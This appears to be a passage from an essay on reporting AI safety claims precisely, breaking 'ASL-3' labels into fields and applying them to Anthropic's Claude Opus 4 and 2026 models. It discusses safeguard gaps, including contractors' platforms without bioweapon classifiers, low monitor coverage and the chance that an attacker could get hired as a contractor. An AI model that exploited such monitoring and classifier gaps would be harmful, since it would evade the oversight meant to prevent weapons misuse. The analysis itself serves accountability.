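A statement about a model's capabilities needs a precise verb. Anthropic "judges" that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, which reads as a finding, but it "treats" Mythos 5 as having them, which could be a precaution. A writer who means that a capability is "not ruled out" should use those words.

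A claim about protections needs a coverage figure because "monitored" can truthfully describe very different levels of coverage. According to ai.rud.is, one of the monitors Anthropic runs on its own staff's use of AI covered 25% of the impactful actions taken through common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools.

Some gaps have to stay secret because publishing them would help attackers, but a developer can still disclose that a gap exists and which field it affects. Anthropic's policy now requires it to acknowledge every redaction in a public Risk Report, though acknowledgment doesn't always help much. The August report lists ten security controls and redacts caveats on six without identifying which six, so readers have to be a little doubtful about all ten.

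The last field keeps readers from giving a review too much credit. METR's review of the February report covered the section on automated research, so it isn't evidence that anyone outside Anthropic checked the classifiers. MCNAIR (2026) assessed the public evidence for Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, which checks only the capability state. The reviewer's independence also matters. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic used its own model, Mythos 5, to look for omissions, with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes, described the section it covered as candid and made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. The exercise was worthwhile, but the entry should state that the reviewer was the developer's own model.

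Writers should include a field even when they have nothing to report in it, and mark it "none found", "not checked" or "not stated", because these mean different things. A journalist who has only a press release may have to write "not stated" in four fields, and can then ask the company about each one.

### Claude Opus 4 at launch

Here is the claim "Claude Opus 4 is an ASL-3 model" rewritten with what Anthropic had published by the model's launch in May 2025.

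| Field | Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Threshold and domain | CBRN-3: significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's own tests covered biological weapons |
| Capability state and date | Not ruled out and not established, as of launch |
| Required standard | The ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards, under version 2.2, because Anthropic could not rule out the threshold |
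| Protections in force | Public app, API and cloud partners: classifiers that block biological-weapons content, plus later monitoring. Exempt customers: manual vetting and monitoring. Staff: access controls and monitoring. Contractors: not stated. Stored weights: ASL-3 security |
| Known gaps and exemptions | No classifiers for chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Some vetted customers exempt from the classifiers. Sophisticated insiders and state programs that target Anthropic out of scope |
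| Who checked | Deloitte graded the bioweapon plans and questioned the model. Government bodies worked on chemical, nuclear and radiological risks. Outside auditors examined an early design of the security program |

The original sentence leaves every field blank or ambiguous. Anthropic's documents provide answers for nearly all of them, so the company was not hiding much, but a reader had to gather those answers from a policy, a system card, an announcement and two reports on the safeguards. The activation report was particularly clear about the capability state.

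The important blank entry is the one for contractors, which should have read "no blocking classifiers". Anthropic didn't know that and might have filled it in wrongly, but a false statement about a particular route is easier to catch than a false general statement.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 models in February 2026

The second claim is "Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are ASL-3 models". The middle column uses the February Risk Report, and the last column shows what changed after Anthropic disclosed the gap on its human feedback platforms.

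| Field | As known in February 2026 | After the August 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and domain | Significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy known chemical or biological weapons, with priority on germs that could cause a pandemic | No change |
| Capability state and date | Not ruled out. The models "potentially" meet the threshold | No change |
| Required standard | ASL-3 protections, under version 3.0 | No change |
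| Protections in force | Public and cloud services: real-time classifiers. Exempt customers: manual vetting. Claude Gov: security clearances and isolated networks. Contractors: not mentioned | Contractors: no blocking classifiers and no record of what they would have flagged, from May 2025 to April 2026 |
| Known gaps and exemptions | Up to 10,000 exemptions at one life sciences company and a few hundred elsewhere. No limit on the number of cleared government users. Sophisticated insiders and attackers with state backing out of scope | Add about 50,000 contractors, whom outside vendors had vetted |
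| Who checked | Anthropic compared its classifiers across several services. METR reviewed a different section | Add Anthropic's own search of the contractors' conversations |
| *Anthropic's risk rating* | *Very low but not negligible* | *Low* |

The label would not have changed between the two columns, so a reader who tracked only "ASL-3" would have missed the whole episode.

The entry for protections was wrong by omission, which Anthropic's regular tests might have caught. Anthropic sent identical prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, and checked that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. The tests evidently didn't cover the contractors' platforms. Anthropic's description of the tests also doesn't mention Microsoft's Azure, where customers could use Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The template should therefore read "not stated" for whether the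 tests covered Azure, though the missing mention isn't evidence of a fault there.

The February report also gives a standard for judging how serious the gap was. Anthropic had expected a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on no more than about one day in five to ten. It wrote in a footnote that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions, this would be somewhat like such a jailbreak, "although worse". On the contractors' platforms, the classifiers were off every day for eleven months.

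The comparison is too harsh in one way, because anyone can use a public jailbreak, whereas only contractors could use these platforms. But according to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have been hired as a contractor by one of its vendors, for instance to do red-teaming.

The fields need dates because safeguards change. In May 2025, Anthropic listed more powerful offline classifiers for monitoring among the measures it used to meet the ASL-3 Standard. By February 2026, it had "de-emphasized" them because the results weren't useful enough to act on. It had also tightened another safeguard by granting exemptions at large organizations to individuals instead of the whole organization. "ASL-3 protections" covered both arrangements, so a 2026 claim that copied the 2025 description would have been wrong about both safeguards.

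A writer should also name the models. The February report's table of classifications has no row for Opus 4, the first ASL-3 model, or for Opus 4.1, though an appendix lists both. The table's last row assigns "other legacy models" to ASL-2. Anthropic describes these models as less capable than Sonnet 4, which excludes Opus 4, but a hurried reader could easily assume Opus 4 is among them.

When a claim turns out to be wrong, the developer should keep the old entry and add a dated correction beside it, as in the table. Overwriting the entry would make the record accurate but hide that people had relied on a false statement for months.

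### A short public version

Few people will read six fields, and a launch post or news story needs only some of them. It can drop the test scores, the list of security controls, the policy version and the reviewers, provided a fuller statement exists elsewhere. It should keep the capability state, the route the protections apply to, the largest known exception and the date. For Opus 4, that might read:

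> As of May 22, 2025, Anthropic has not ruled out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. ASL-3 protections apply to public use of the model, but their filters cover only biological weapons. Some vetted customers are exempt from the filters.

For the February claim, in its corrected form:

> In February 2026, Anthropic had not ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 and three similar models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic released these models to the public with ASL-3 protections. About 50,000 contractors could use Anthropic's models without the biological-weapons filters, a gap the company disclosed in August.

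The February version, written at the time, would have mentioned the thousands of exempt users instead of the contractors. It would still have been misleading, but "the public used these models" would have been limited to what Anthropic had checked, while "these models are protected to ASL-3" is a much stronger claim.

A short version can also misstate the long one. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which gave the alignment risk as "low" where the body of the document had "very low". That error overstated the company's estimate of the risk, but another could understate it. It is safest to complete the six fields first and copy the summary's wording from them.

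The single label's brevity matters most to headline writers, who have the least room. "Anthropic releases ASL-3 model Opus 4" is six words, half the length of "Anthropic releases Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, can't rule out weapons risk", but most readers would learn almost nothing from the shorter one.
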